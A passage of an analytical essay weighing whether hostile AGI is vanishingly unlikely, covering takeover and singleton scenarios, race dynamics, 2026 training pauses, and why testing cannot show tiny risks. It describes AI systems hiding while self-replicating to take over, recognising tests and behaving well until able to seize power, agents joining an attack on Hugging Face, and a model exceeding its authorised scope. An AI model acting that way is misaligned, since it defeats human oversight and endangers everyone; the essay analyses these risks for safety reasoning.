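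Open-weight models make this a serious problem for premise 4, because their developers can't control what people do with the copies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may have changed since then. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its newest open-weight model scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, compared with 58 for the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, though index points don't translate directly into months. If open models trail by a year when the first AGIs arrive, and developers still publish weights, anyone with enough computing power could download an AGI a year later and retrain it. Governments could forbid publication, but they would have to do so in every country with a capable developer.

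Traits also spread between lineages without anyone planning it. Developers read the same research, copy one another's training methods and sometimes train on the output of other companies' models. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Since a model trained on another's output can pick up that model's traits, good or bad, lineages with different owners might share a flaw and fail together.

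### One project far ahead, or many together?

A project can stop its rivals only if it reaches AGI well before them and can turn that lead into power. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely this is.

Robin Hanson, an economist, imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson compares this plan with the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because a useful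 tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

He also lists conditions that determine how large a lead the winner of a technological competition will have. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when one win makes the next easier, or when a competitor can easily seize and defend something valuable. It shrinks when competitors need one another's products, share standards and find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributes mainly to information leaking more easily.

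Yudkowsky accepts these conditions but adds *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A better mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers cleverer, whereas an AI that improves its own design will be better at making the next improvement. He also points out that an AI could take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then keep other AIs out. He doesn't regard dominance as harmful in itself, since a mind more powerful than all others might still leave people alone.

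So far, AI development looks more like Hanson's picture. In late 2026, five American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) were developing models at or near the frontier, and several Chinese companies were following them. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in Artificial Analysis's table of 7 September. But people still direct the research at all these companies, so the companies' closeness is weak evidence about what would happen once an AI could improve itself without human direction.

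In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and Goertzel combine parts of both pictures. They expect the first AGI that can do AI research to set off a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence. But they doubt that a lone inventor would outpace larger teams, or that a larger team could keep such a long project secret. They also expect that as the explosion approached, governments would do everything they could to reach it before their rivals.

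The value of a head start depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel contrast an AGI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. If a rival is six months behind and improves at the same rate, the leader is about 7 per cent more intelligent than its rival in the slow case and eight times as intelligent in the fast case. The slow case could arise if the AGI needs a rare supercomputer, and the fast one if it runs on open-source software and ordinary hardware. Such software and hardware would also make the leader's AGI easy to copy.

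The leading project could also copy its own AGI. Once an AGI has become a world expert in some field, its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows, whereas people have to train each human expert from scratch. Peter Bishop, a futurist who wrote a commentary on Loosemore and Goertzel, thinks a team of AGIs is more likely to start the explosion than a single machine. A team of exact copies would begin with the same motives, so the leading project could grow much larger without adding a new lineage. That supports premise 4 only if the project grows fast enough to stop the other projects.

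### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes what complete prevention would look like. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligence that nobody could thwart. It might interfere very little in daily life and act only to guarantee security. It could also arise from a shared moral code, if enough agents followed it, favored others who did, and could detect violations.

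A singleton would make premise 4 true as long as it kept control, since a hostile AGI would threaten its supremacy. It could also end arms races and restrain the selection pressure that Hendrycks expects to favour ruthless systems. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. A project with a decisive lead in AI could form one by using its superior technology to keep others from catching up.

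The main disadvantage of a singleton is that everything depends on one agency. If a country adopts ruinous policies today, some of its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of this could correct a bad singleton, and surveillance and mind-control technology might make it permanent. Trying to create one by force could also start a war with states still able to resist.

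The amount of surveillance would depend on the hardware needed to build an AGI. If it requires a large data centre, inspectors can watch data centres and the factories that make advanced chips. If ordinary computers are enough, the singleton has to monitor almost everyone who owns one. A singleton would also make a mistake in premise 1 much more harmful, because it could use its power to keep out hostile rivals to block better ones too, along with anyone who wants to correct the mistake.

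### Herd's argument

Having the power to stop rivals is not the same as being willing to use it. The alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, supposes that developers have solved the technical problem and can make AGIs that do what they want. He argues that disaster could easily follow:

1. The first AGIs will probably take orders from their owners. People who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole, and obedience is probably easier to build in than good values.
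2. If AI improves fairly slowly, no early AGI will be able to disable every rival project at a stroke. It would have to sabotage them by hacking and then watch for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, so its owners might not dare to try.
3. AGIs that can improve themselves will therefore spread to more and more owners.
4. Eventually someone will order an AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, make itself more intelligent and take over. The first to do so will probably win.

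Herd compares the last step to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. They would all do better if everyone kept the peace than if everyone attacked, but a player who keeps the peace while another attacks loses everything. He expects the worst people to strike first, because a decent person is less willing to risk mass destruction. Such an attack would be misuse by people rather than malevolence on the machines' part.

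An AGI with good values could refuse such orders, but a reader of Herd's essay pointed out that anyone can easily turn an open-weight model with good values into one that simply obeys. This route to peace therefore depends on the ethics of the people who control the models.

Another reader noticed a tension between steps 2 and 4. If the first attack succeeds, it must have stopped every other AGI, so stopping them can't be as hard as step 2 suggests. Herd agreed that attack and prevention require the same abilities. He worries that good people will put off a bloody and risky act until someone worse performs it.

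A third reader thought attackers would have far fewer resources than defenders. Herd replied that an AGI with self-replicating factories could grow exponentially in secret, and the reader answered that the defenders could grow exponentially too. The outcome depends heavily on their relative growth rates. Suppose the attacker starts with 1 per cent of the defenders' resources. If both sides double their resources every two months, the attacker will still have 1 per cent of the defenders' resources after ten years. If the attacker doubles every month while the defenders still take two months because they want to limit the damage from so many factories, the attacker will catch up in just over 13 months. But it has to stay hidden until then, and if the defenders have a 20 per cent chance of finding it each month, its chance of lasting 13 months is about 5 per cent.

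Other readers hoped for cooperation. One argued that the peaceful AGIs and their owners form a natural coalition that grows as more of them appear and makes it harder for an aggressor to hide. Herd answered that cooperation protects people now because everyone needs other people, but an AGI with its own factories might need no one. A later reply to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* proposes that the first owner tell its AGI to serve all of humanity and invite others to join an alliance. This works only if more people join than act alone, and it helps if a well-funded alliance is hard to keep up with.

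Another proposal was for manufacturers to make AI chips that stop working without a regular supply of certificates issued under an international treaty, so that seizing the chips would be useless. Herd doubted that such chips could withstand tampering by a determined state, and expected better algorithms to make existing chips powerful enough before long.

After the discussion, Herd thought the world could survive a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments for a while, but not indefinitely. He also changed his mind about step 2, and came to expect the first owners to try to stop others from building AGIs even if this was risky. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits of their own AGI. That would be very close to a singleton. His argument is a good reason to doubt that obedient AGIs would be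 safe in everyone's hands, but the claim that whoever attacks first wins is still a guess, because it depends on weapons nobody has built.

### When one lineage turns hostile

If 20 lineages arise independently, each with a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Bringing this down to 1 per cent would require cutting each lineage's risk to about 1 in 2,000.

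The chance of a hostile lineage is lower if the lineages share their flaws. If all 20 copied the same method and will either turn hostile together or not at all, that chance is only 1 per cent. But if they did turn hostile, no benign AGIs would be left to resist them.

Even when the lineages differ, a single hostile AGI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. People might notice it early and shut it down, or it might lack the resources for an attack. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an online exchange from 2019, LeCun claims that a machine built only to neutralise an evil superintelligence "will win every time" if the two have similar computing resources. His reason is that specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador suggests protector robots that would make it risky for other robots to kill people. Yoshua Bengio, another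 pioneer of neural networks, summarises the opposing view that such defenders could also be misaligned, and would have weapons.

LeCun's rule is doubtful here, because a defender that has to anticipate every kind of attack isn't doing a specialised job. We also can't assume that other machines will join the defence, since most of the agents that METR examined after the attack on Hugging Face had joined the attackers.

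Defenders may also have to follow rules that attackers ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) notes that an AI working for a security company can protect its clients' computers but can legally do little beyond that. An AI police force can act only after someone breaks the law, and only on its own territory. An AI army that acts in another country may start a war. But defenders may have more money, public trust and help from the authorities than attackers do. The article concludes that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, so the world might face an existential threat even if developers solve alignment.

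It also argues that defenders have to protect every field in which one successful attack would be enough for a takeover. Suppose an attack with biological weapons has to get past three independent safeguards, each of which misses 20 per cent of attacks. It will succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. An attacker who can also try four other equally well-defended fields has about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding in at least one. If one of the five fields has only one such safeguard, the chance rises to about 23 per cent.

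Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust good AGIs enough to let them do what defence requires. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He considers extreme measures, including using force to stop anyone from creating AGI and relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct. The second measure would give up corrigibility, one of the main safeguards against mistakes in premise 1.

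Defence can still greatly reduce the danger. If the other lineages stop nine out of ten hostile ones before they cause a catastrophe, the 18 per cent falls to about 2 per cent. That risk is still not negligible, and nobody knows whether defenders would do that well.

### Racing and the pauses of 2026

The risk in each lineage also depends on how much competitors pressure one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins.

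A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. Suppose everyone knows how capable the teams are, and the leader's capability exceeds that of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just under *s* − Δ. This would be worth almost *s* − Δ to the rival, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is therefore safe from being overtaken only if

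*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader can take precautions of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, it can take precautions of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent. A leader whose lead is at least as large as *e* can take every precaution.

These figures come from a simple model and are not forecasts, but they illustrate how reducing one risk can increase another. The leaks and shared standards that Hanson describes make it harder for one project to dominate the world, but they also shrink the leader's advantage, which increases the pressure to cut corners on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that additional teams can also raise the danger, and that it grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

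Some events in 2026 fit the model. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the model behaves in roughly the same way, taking full precautions only when Δ is large enough.

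Yet competition didn't prevent every pause. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that same month. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after its agents caused further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Companies in a close race can evidently slow down for a while, at least after an alarming incident, but each decides for itself when to start again.

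Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more lasting arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments that may not agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but neither promised to slow down.

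## How large is the residual risk, and could anyone show that it is small?

The *residual risk* is the chance that a hostile AGI arises despite all the precautions in the argument. According to premise 5, this chance is tiny. Better designs and pauses may reduce it, but that doesn't show that a hostile AGI is "vanishingly unlikely".

### What "vanishingly unlikely" would have to mean

Aviation engineers do use figures for very small risks. Critical systems in airliners must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this standard would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.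 They also mention a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours.

AGIs would need to meet a stricter standard than planes do, because a plane crash kills hundreds of people, while a hostile AGI might kill everyone. AGIs could also run for far more hours than any fleet flies. A million copies running day and night for 30 years would run for about 260 billion hours, so at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, we should expect about 260 catastrophic failures.

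That calculation treats every hour as an independent risk. If all the copies have the same motives, most of the risk may lie in whether those motives are right from the start. A simpler approach is to set one standard for the whole future, such as a one-in-a-million chance that any AGI ever turns hostile and succeeds. Even this standard is fairly lenient, because with eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

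### Why testing cannot establish such figures

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. This equals 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So if a system passes all *n* trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains its use in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. If none of 3,000 patients has a stroke, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure.

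In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy shrinks to 16 days.

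Language models partly fit this exception. They answer short questions in seconds, and developers can run many copies at once, so three billion short tests would be expensive but possible. However, a hostile AGI might reveal itself only over a long project in which it had real power. If each trial took a month, a million copies running at once would need 250 years to complete three billion trials.

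Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone with no prior opinion, after seeing a system run for *t* hours without a failure, should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without one. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation, or about 114,000 years. They use a related formula for a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous applications, which gives it a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again. After ten benign generations of AGI, there would be a 1 in 12 risk that the next one wasn't benign.

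This is too pessimistic for anyone with other good reasons to trust the machines, but nearly all of their confidence would have to come from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and then expects it to last a million hours must have expected this almost as strongly before the test.

Repairing a system doesn't solve the problem, because testers find the frequent faults first and the remaining ones are rarer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired system. A developer who retrains a model every few months never builds up a long record for any version.

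Several moderately reliable safeguards, such as Loosemore's weak constraints, are very reliable together if they fail independently, but testing can't establish that they do. Suppose three programs vote on every decision, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, that is over 300 times as often as expected, yet a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

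Mathematical proof can help, but it applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and someone still has to check that the description matches the real world. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

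Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject about twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. They denied having set any fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made it more important to know whether the tests were trustworthy.

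### Tests that differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations a system will meet in use. Such a sample is hard to get even for ordinary software, whose reliability varies greatly from one user to another. For an AGI, the most important situation is one in which it could seize power and get away with it. Developers can't safely test it in that situation, so they have to rely on imitations.

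The AGI may also recognise the imitations. Ordinary software does this only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can do it without being programmed to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, recognised that an automatic scorer would judge them.

Suppose we think there is a 1 per cent chance that an AGI is hostile and will misbehave whenever it believes that nobody is testing it. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, as a benign AGI would, so even a million passes should leave our estimate at 1 per cent. If it fails to recognise one test in 1,000, it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 tests, and a perfect record should reduce our estimate to about 1 in 2 million. Realistic tests can therefore provide very strong evidence. But this calculation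 assumes that the AGI's mistakes are independent, and a more capable AGI might make none. It might also behave well in ordinary use until it had a good opportunity to misbehave.

Developers can sometimes forecast behaviour that is too rare to appear in their tests. A model can answer the same query in different ways, so a query it usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of such an answer the query's *elicitation probability*. They study how the highest elicitation probability among a set of queries grows as the number of queries increases.

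Let *p* be the elicitation probability of the worst query in a set. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *p* tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the set becomes ten times as large. Suppose −ln *p* is 10 for a typical set of 100 queries and 5 for a set of 1,000. We can then expect it to be 2.5 for 10,000 queries and 1.25 for 100,000. In order of set size, these values make *p* 0.005, 0.7, 8 and 29 per cent. Testers who tried a hundred queries would almost certainly miss this behaviour, but the worst query in a large deployment could elicit it often. To make a real forecast, the researchers fit this trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their test set.

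They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. They report that the approach works for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, and for some power-seeking behaviour as well as misuse.

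This improves on waiting for a failure, and it could warn developers about many ordinary dangers. It is less useful for showing that an AGI will never turn hostile. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, and their method can only extend a trend already visible in the tests. An AGI that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power may show no such trend.

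### The chance that the argument is wrong

If testing can't show that a risk is tiny, a theoretical argument might. Physicists used such arguments when critics feared that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. Let X be the disaster, A the statement that the argument is sound, and ¬A the statement that it isn't. The overall probability is

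P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose we are 90 per cent confident in an argument that the risk of a hostile AGI is one in a billion, and we think the risk is 5 per cent if the argument is flawed. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5 per cent. These inputs are only illustrative, and nobody has measured either the 90 per cent or the 5 per cent. But nearly all of the result comes from the second term, so even an argument that put the risk at zero would leave it at 0.5 per cent. To get below one in a million, we would need at least 99.998 per cent confidence in the argument, or a good reason to think that the risk would be small even if the argument failed.

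Ord and colleagues give a milder example. They suppose that an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. A reported risk of one in a billion then becomes about one in a million. They think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic figure for the chance of a flaw. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

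High stakes don't prevent such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. An accelerator at Brookhaven ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth's long survival, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the laws of physics are. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula includes the risk if the argument is flawed.

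The same problem affects even more extreme figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Strigini (2025) observes that intensive and expensive analyses are often wrong, in slides on the safety claims that authorities rely on when they approve a system (*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*).

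Physicists at least start from well-tested theories, but the argument about benign lineages depends on four premises about machines nobody has built. If the premises were independent, we would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each to be 90 per cent sure of all four.

Ord and colleagues argue that although greater uncertainty is generally as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it, an estimate already close to zero is more likely to rise, because almost any alternative is higher. They say this reasoning would not forbid every action. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. People can, however, describe plausible mechanisms for a hostile AGI, including a thief retraining a benign one.

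Several independent arguments can greatly reduce the uncertainty. A safety report on the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would quickly decay. Even if they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests that they couldn't. If they could, cosmic rays hitting dense stars would also have made any kind that could consume the Earth quickly, and those black holes would have destroyed stars we can still observe. The later steps provide protection if the earlier ones fail. For AGI, one argument might concern the machine's motives and another the ability of people and other AGIs to stop it. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, and the risk were 5 per cent when both failed, adding the second argument would cut the total risk from 0.5 to about 0.05 per cent. But both arguments might depend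 on recognising a hostile machine in time, so a single mistake could defeat both.

### What experts and developers have estimated

Most published estimates of AI risk come from expert judgement. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When asked about the chance of such an outcome being caused by people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the discrepancy suggests that the figures depend heavily on wording.

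The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, which is still about 1 in 260. Skill at forecasting a year or two ahead may not extend to the end of the century, but experts on a technology may also exaggerate its importance.

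The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the problem into steps in a 2021 report. His argument has six premises, which Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Carlsmith's premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
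| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Readers can see which step they disagree with, but the result is sensitive to the probability assigned to each one. Someone who put the third premise at 10 per cent instead of 40 would get about 1.3 per cent.

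Almost none of these estimates separates malevolence from other causes. The survey covers every way AI could cause the outcome, including misuse, and the tournament forecasts cover extinction whatever the machine's motives. Carlsmith's systems seek power because it is useful for their other goals, so they do harm mostly out of indifference. Malevolent machines would presumably account for a small share of the total. But if the total is 5 per cent and their share is 1 in 100, the risk is still 1 in 2,000. It would fall to one in a million only if malevolence accounted for 1 in 50,000 of these catastrophes.

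Developers also rate the risk from their own models. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in September 2026. These words have no fixed numerical meaning, so they can't support a claim about one chance in a million. A rating of present models is also weak evidence about much later ones. The change suggests that a developer's confidence can weaken within months.

Readers can reasonably distrust all these figures, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers often have nothing better. The engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with rough and contested judgements. This is a good reason to take the estimates seriously, but not to treat them as measurements.

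### The case against high estimates

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises one of the main reasons for high estimates. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have proved *power-seeking theorems*, which seem to show that machines with a wide range of goals will try to gain power. Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish that machines will want power so strongly that they permanently disempower humanity, as the case for catastrophe requires. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

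One of the best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent that moves through a set of states and receives a reward in each. Shutting down takes it to a single state it can never leave, while staying on gives it access to many. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, more arrangements favour staying on than shutting down. In this sense, "most" goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

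Thorstad objects that designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. A person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her has more immoral options than moral ones, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the agent's world, a large network of harmless states where it can count sheep forever but can never leave. By the same theorem, going to Dreamland would now be the best choice under most goals. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, then we can learn little about what it will do by counting states. If it wouldn't, designers could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland.

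Thorstad also thinks many models depict machines as both very wise and very foolish, clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to appreciate the reasons against doing so. Loosemore raised a similar complaint, and the same answer applies, because understanding a moral reason is different from acting on it. Thorstad anticipates this answer and replies that anyone who gives it has to argue that machines will lack moral motivation, not just assume it.

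That is fair, but anyone who claims that hostile machines are vanishingly unlikely has the same burden, since the theorems' weaknesses don't show that designers will succeed in giving AGIs good motives. Thorstad's criticism could justify lowering an estimate like Carlsmith's, perhaps by a lot, if the estimate relied heavily on these theorems, but it gives no reason to go as low as one in a million.

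Agar argues that Bostrom's thought experiments show that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to exterminate them, but not that progress in AI is likely to produce one. He thinks it is rational to expect a solution to the problem of AI control because we know where it will come from, and he compares the problem to battery design. In 2016 nobody could build a battery that would take an electric car 600 kilometres, but designers could expect to succeed by continuing the work they were doing. He contrasts both problems with travelling back in time to capture a live *Tyrannosaurus*, for which it would be silly to start building cages because nobody has any idea how to make the trip.

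The comparison is plausible for errors that engineers can observe and correct in weak machines, but less plausible for errors that appear only when a machine is too powerful to correct. A battery designer can also test each new battery in a car and try again if it fails.

Agar adds that a small risk may be worth taking. A morning jog briefly raises the chance of a fatal heart attack, but for most healthy people the benefits outweigh that risk. Progress in AI might help with cancer, climate change and poverty, and he thinks refusing it because of a very improbable disaster would be an overreaction. The general principle is sound, but doctors can compare the risks and benefits of jogging because they have records of many people who exercise, and joggers mainly risk their own lives. Agar has no comparable evidence for his judgement that an unfriendly superintelligence is very improbable.

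A related worry is *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone uses the threat of an enormous but absurdly improbable disaster to justify almost any demand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that AI risk is different because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. To reject those probabilities, a sceptic needs a better estimate, which a general dislike of reasoning about small risks doesn't provide.

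Agar's case for continuing AI research doesn't need premise 5. Someone might accept a 1 per cent risk of disaster if the expected benefits were great enough, without pretending that the risk was one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini recommended similar honesty about software. If nobody can show that a system meets an extreme requirement, the authorities can openly set a less strict one, at least at first. How much risk to accept then becomes a social and political decision. AGI would affect everyone, and most people have no say in what its developers build.
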